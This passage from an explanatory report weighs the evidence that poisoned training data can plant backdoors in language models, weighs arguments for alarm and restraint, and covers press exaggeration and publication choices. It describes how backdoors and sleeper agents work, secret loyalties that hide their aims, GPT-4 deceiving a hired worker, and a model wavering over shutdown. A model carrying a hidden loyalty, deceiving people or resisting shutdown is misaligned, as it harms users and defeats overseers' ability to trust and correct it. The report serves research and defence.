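A user with the weights can also run a backdoor scanner or try one of the removal methods, but neither can show that a model is clean. NIST therefore recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage a compromised model can do, for example by restricting its permissions.

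## Expert arguments over how alarming the demonstrations are

Whether precautions like these are worth taking depends on how likely a harmful attack is, and experts disagree about that. An attack on training data has many steps, and each experiment covers only a few of them.

### The chain a harmful attack has to complete

For poisoned pretraining data to do harm, an attacker has to want the result enough to try, put text where a crawler will collect it, and get that text past the developer's curation. The model has to learn the behaviour and keep it through post-training. The trigger then has to occur while somebody is using the model, and the model's response has to do damage before anyone stops it.

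The table shows how much of this chain the main studies covered. "Assumed" means the researchers supplied the link themselves, for example by adding poison to the corpus or typing the trigger.

| Link | 250-document experiment | *Sleeper Agents* | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Looked for past attacks, found none |
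| The text gets in | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Simulated | Tested for image links, estimated for Wikipedia |
| It survives curation | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Tested on public filters | Left out |
| The model learns the behaviour | Tested | Assumed | Tested | Tested | Left out |
| It lasts through post-training | Roughly imitated | Tested | Tested | Tested with fine-tuning only | Left out |
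| The trigger occurs | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | No trigger needed | Left out |
| The response does damage | Left out | Left out | Commands checked but not run | Left out | Left out |
| Nobody stops it | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Nobody in the table tested the last link, because researchers usually study safeguards separately, on backdoors they have planted themselves.

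A planted document needs far fewer steps to work than poisoned training data, because no model has to learn anything. Germain, with a hot dog ranking, and Guerra and colleagues, with invented claims, completed most of those steps on public chatbots, though the claims were harmless.

### Why the results can't be multiplied

If L₁ to L₈ are the eight links, the chance that one attempt does harm is

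P(harm) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L₈ | L₁, …, L₇)

where each factor is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones did. If every factor were 90%, the result would be 43%. If every factor were 50%, it would be 0.4%. An experiment that shows one link to be possible only establishes that its factor isn't zero. Even if a factor were 100%, the result could still be almost anything, because it would depend on the other seven.

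Evidence that one step in an attack is unlikely to succeed is more informative, because the chance of harm can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. For example, if developers could show that their filters stop 99.9% of poisoning campaigns, an attempt would have at most a 0.1% chance of doing harm, however easily models learn backdoors.

Published success rates can't simply be plugged into the formula. Hu and colleagues' largest agent wrote the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment would get into the corpus from 0.13% of crawled pages. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.12%, which isn't a meaningful probability because one is a share of prompts and the other a share of web pages. The agent had also learned from about half a million documents that were nothing like Graf and colleagues' short comments.

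The links also depend on each other, so an attacker can't combine the best result for each link if those results came from different kinds of text. A model easily learns to produce gibberish, but gibberish rarely survived when another model rewrote the page. False product claims usually survived rewriting, but the preference that such claims planted mostly faded in fine-tuning.

Even comparing success rates is often a mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on tests that measured different things or measured them poorly. Their main example is jailbreaks, but poisoning studies have the same problem. One team counts a prompt as a success if the attack works at least once in 32 tries, while another reports an average rise in perplexity.

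A small chance per attempt wouldn't settle the matter either, because there could be many attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

But attempts against the same developer are unlikely to be independent, since one good filter could stop all of them.

### The case for alarm

One reason for alarm is that attacking may be much easier than defending. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that a few hundred documents can create a backdoor, while defending against them takes far more work. That comparison holds for writing the documents, but getting them into a corpus could take many more attempts, perhaps on 190,000 pages by one rough calculation.

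Detection is also poor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, calls the threat "real and strategic". It adds that no single organisation can realistically check all the public data and third-party models it relies on.

A backdoor can do more harm in an AI agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can act on its own, without a person following its bad advice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that a backdoor in an agent can affect its planning, its use of tools, the commands it runs and what it stores in memory.

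The most persuasive argument for alarm is probably that the damage would be hard to repair. In *AI Integrity*, a report with recommendations for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine an attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn how it filters data and poison the training of its coding agent. The agent then adds subtle flaws to American software. The company finds out only nine months later, when the agent has written much of the country's new code. Withdrawing the model doesn't repair that code, and nobody can tell which parts are safe, so governments and businesses have to rewrite years of work.

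The scenario is fictional and assumes that every step of the attack succeeds. It also starts with a break-in, so it gives little evidence about what strangers could do if they can only post text on the web. And because the planted flaws are no more frequent than an AI's ordinary mistakes, programmers who check for ordinary mistakes might catch some of them. But regardless of these details, the longer a backdoor in a coding agent stays hidden, the more code somebody has to check afterwards.

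### Who might try it

Banerjee and Aarne also assess who might attack an AI system in this way. Their assessment covers tampering by any route, including from inside a company.

| Possible attacker | How likely to try | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Most likely | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
| Company insiders | Moderately likely | Criminal prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely, but less likely to succeed | Small budgets and limited skills |
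| AI agents with goals of their own | Probably not yet able to | Limited abilities, which may soon improve |
| Criminals after money | Not a leading candidate | Theft and ransomware pay better |

These rankings are judgements based on motives, resources and past behaviour, not counts of attacks. Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening, but their example is the unconfirmed DeepSeek R1 case. They also take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, which goes well beyond the sizes tested.

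The low ranking of criminals can be reconciled with Microsoft's discovery that 31 companies had tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, because those companies only had to put a button on a website. People who want money will probably use the cheapest method, which is rarely poisoning pretraining data.

Governments and insiders can avoid some of the obstacles that other attackers face. An intelligence agency can wait years for results and keep trying after many failures. An insider who can edit training data doesn't need a crawler to pick up the poisoned text, and may know exactly what the filters remove.

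### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty serves one person or organisation while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term danger. They worry less about a biased model, because testers can find the bias by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find but still depends on a trigger, which a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would not need. Such a model would work out how to help that person or organisation in each new situation, and when to hide what it was doing.

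Banerjee and Aarne don't claim that anyone has built a model with a secret loyalty. They think current models can't scheme on somebody's behalf but may soon be able to. They see the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty as mainly a matter of how capable the model is, so a method that plants a simple bias today might plant something much worse in a later model. The small scale of existing demonstrations is therefore only partly reassuring.

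But the argument gives little reason to fear text on the open web. Banerjee and Aarne concede that it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could create a sophisticated loyalty, because this may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. Most post-training data is private, so changing it usually takes an insider. They are especially concerned about senior executives, who may have the authority to override security controls. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a first small experiment on narrower loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, but a language model that screened the training data could pick out poisoned examples.

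A company worried about secret loyalties should watch who can change its post-training data at least as closely as it watches what its crawlers collect.

### The case for restraint

Some of the best arguments for restraint come from the researchers behind the 250-document experiment. In its announcement, Anthropic described the backdoors as simple and the planted behaviour as low-stakes. It also noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* also quotes the researchers as saying that the gibberish backdoor is "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models".

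A year later, Hu and colleagues answered the objection that the behaviour was trivial by planting a command. But their best result took about half a million documents, which makes the attack look much harder to carry out.

Poisoning pretraining data also gives an attacker very little control. They may wait a year to learn whether a developer used their text, and they can't test it on the finished model beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne, though concerned about poisoning, call this approach "spray and pray". An attacker who posts on the open web also can't choose whose model learns the behaviour. Developers in different countries may collect the same pages, so a government that plants a backdoor could end up with it in its own country's models. Anyone else who discovers the trigger can use it too.

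Easier attacks are available as well. Help Net Security reports that attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection succeed about half the time.

Most criminals and advertisers would probably choose the easier method. An intelligence agency might try to plant a backdoor even with a low chance of success, particularly if it had help from inside the company, because the backdoor would be in every copy of the model and might stay unnoticed for years.

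The lack of confirmed attacks can't settle the argument, since it could mean either that capable attackers prefer other methods or that nobody has found their backdoors.

### The harm done by exaggeration

Overstating the danger can itself do harm. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues warn that moral panic about disinformation can reduce trust in the media and increase support for repressive policies. It can also distract from more ordinary problems, such as criminals who use AI to write phishing messages or adapt malware. Propagandists may even want the attention. One pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, flooded analysts with requests to debunk its claims.

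Alyukov and colleagues also argue that a chatbot will pass on Kremlin disinformation only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. They conclude that people are unlikely to come across such answers in normal use. Their conclusion does not ease concerns about hidden backdoors, however.

In a 2025 commentary for UTS, an Australian university, the media researcher Alena Radina gives an example of an inflated claim. The broadcaster ABC quoted John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow, as saying that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's AI. That number is close to NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated false claims in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard chose those claims because the Pravda network had spread them, so its figure doesn't measure what share of AI systems has been infected.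 In a quick test that she calls anecdotal, Radina asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine. Neither cited a Pravda site, and both rejected two of the false claims that NewsGuard had used.

Dismissing the subject because some reports exaggerate it would also be a mistake. A developer who thought poisoning was pure hype would have little reason to keep good records of its data, and without them it would be unable to investigate a real case.

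### Whether the demonstrations are too contrived

Another criticism concerns how researchers stage their demonstrations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the 250-document experiment, and says it takes the risks seriously.

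Summerfield and colleagues compare these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported impressive moments, such as when a chimpanzee signed "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Many claims rest on anecdotes, and many studies lack a proper control condition or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one well-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire an online worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. A frightening story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a model wavers between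 finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, people may say that it is resisting its controllers, though they wouldn't be alarmed if it wavered between recommending two desserts.

The better poisoning experiments avoid most of these problems. Souly et al. and Hu et al. both used controls, and both measured what the models wrote, so neither team had to infer a model's goals. The question of goals matters more for the models in *Sleeper Agents* that wrote out deceptive plans.

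Case reports are more open to this criticism. The DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, for example, is an anecdote without a control, like the one about the chimpanzee and the swan.

Poisoning experiments are contrived in a different way, because the researchers carry out several steps of the attack themselves. That is a reasonable way to study the remaining steps.

### What the headlines said about 250 documents

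Press coverage of the 250-document experiment made a careful result sound more alarming. The largest model the team pretrained had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Yet Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that the attack had worked on the largest models on the market.

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* went further and claimed that 250 files could make advanced models "collapse instantly". But the models wrote normally unless a prompt contained the trigger. The article also lists Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that began to produce nonsense, but the researchers had fine-tuned those two in separate experiments to plant other behaviours.

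Some reports included steps that the experiment had not tested. According to Futurism's *Eat This, Trust Me*, the researchers had found that posting 250 documents online could create a backdoor, because AI companies would collect them. The researchers had actually put the documents directly into their own training data, without posting them online.

EWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* compared the poison, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, to a teaspoon of toxin in an Olympic swimming pool. Such a pool holds about 2.5 million litres, so the equivalent amount would be

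0.0000016 × 2,500,000 = 4 litres

That is about 800 teaspoons. The real share was small enough without the exaggeration.

Researchers as well as journalists overstated the result. In a summary for an Oxford research group, two of Souly and colleagues wrote that 250 documents could create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reveals that as few as 250 malicious documents are all it* bases its broad claim on nearly identical words in Anthropic's announcement. The summary gives the sizes of the models, but a reader could easily take "regardless of model size" to include models larger than those tested. It could have said "at every size we tested, up to 13 billion weights" with little added length.

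Several of the articles include caveats further down, which people who read only the headlines would miss. Nolan says the test used a harmless behaviour, TechRadar says the work doesn't confirm more serious risks, and eWeek says further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Nolan in an interview that he worries about a model dropping its safety training when certain words appear, which the team had tested only in fine-tuning. He also worries about a model becoming less helpful to particular groups, identified by their language or interests. People would quickly notice if a model refused to answer them at all, he says, but slightly worse answers would be harder to detect. He advises companies to check their data sources as manufacturers check their suppliers, and not to rely on the size of a dataset for protection.

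### Official assessments

The most authoritative assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is cautious. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Tampering means interfering with an AI system's development to change how it behaves later, and the report states that its feasibility in practice "has not been established".

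According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts argue that attackers will be able to give models hidden objectives that are hard to detect, and that more capable models will pursue them in more sophisticated ways. Others think security measures will be enough to prevent tampering. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these views or estimate a probability, but they warn that attacks on an AI system are especially serious when an organisation uses it for sensitive work, such as defending its own computers.

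*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, also published in February 2026, expresses much more certainty that the threat is real. The two assessments are less opposed than they seem, because the TrojAI report also covers models that an organisation gets from somebody else. Researchers have shown many times that a malicious supplier can build a backdoor into such a model, without having to get past a crawler or a filter. It is much less clear whether an outsider could plant one in a leading company's model.

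Both assessments also predate Hu and colleagues' experiment, which makes it harder to argue that post-training will reliably remove a harmful backdoor.

### Whether to publish such work

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that if poisoning is easier than people thought, publishing that fact might encourage someone to try it. They published partly because the gibberish attack was already in the research literature, and they did not release their code or data. They also argue that defenders need to know about attacks they had thought impossible.

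Anthropic adds that the result helps defenders more than attackers, whose main obstacle is access to the training data. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that poisoning may be more feasible than people believed. If access is the main obstacle, the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough should not much encourage attackers or alarm anyone else.

Publication has encouraged at least one group, the organisers of Poison Fountain. Withholding the code probably made little difference to people like them, since the paper explains how the team made its documents.

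Publication also gave developers a useful warning that adding more clean data may not protect a model from a backdoor. To learn this, they needed the comparison between model sizes, not just a vague statement that poisoning is possible. They did not need the exact trigger or the text of the poisoned documents.

But withholding those details makes it harder for other researchers to check the result. The mixed results of the attempt to repeat *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models show why such checks matter. One compromise is to publish the design and results, including the failures, and share the poisoned data only with researchers who have a good reason to use it.
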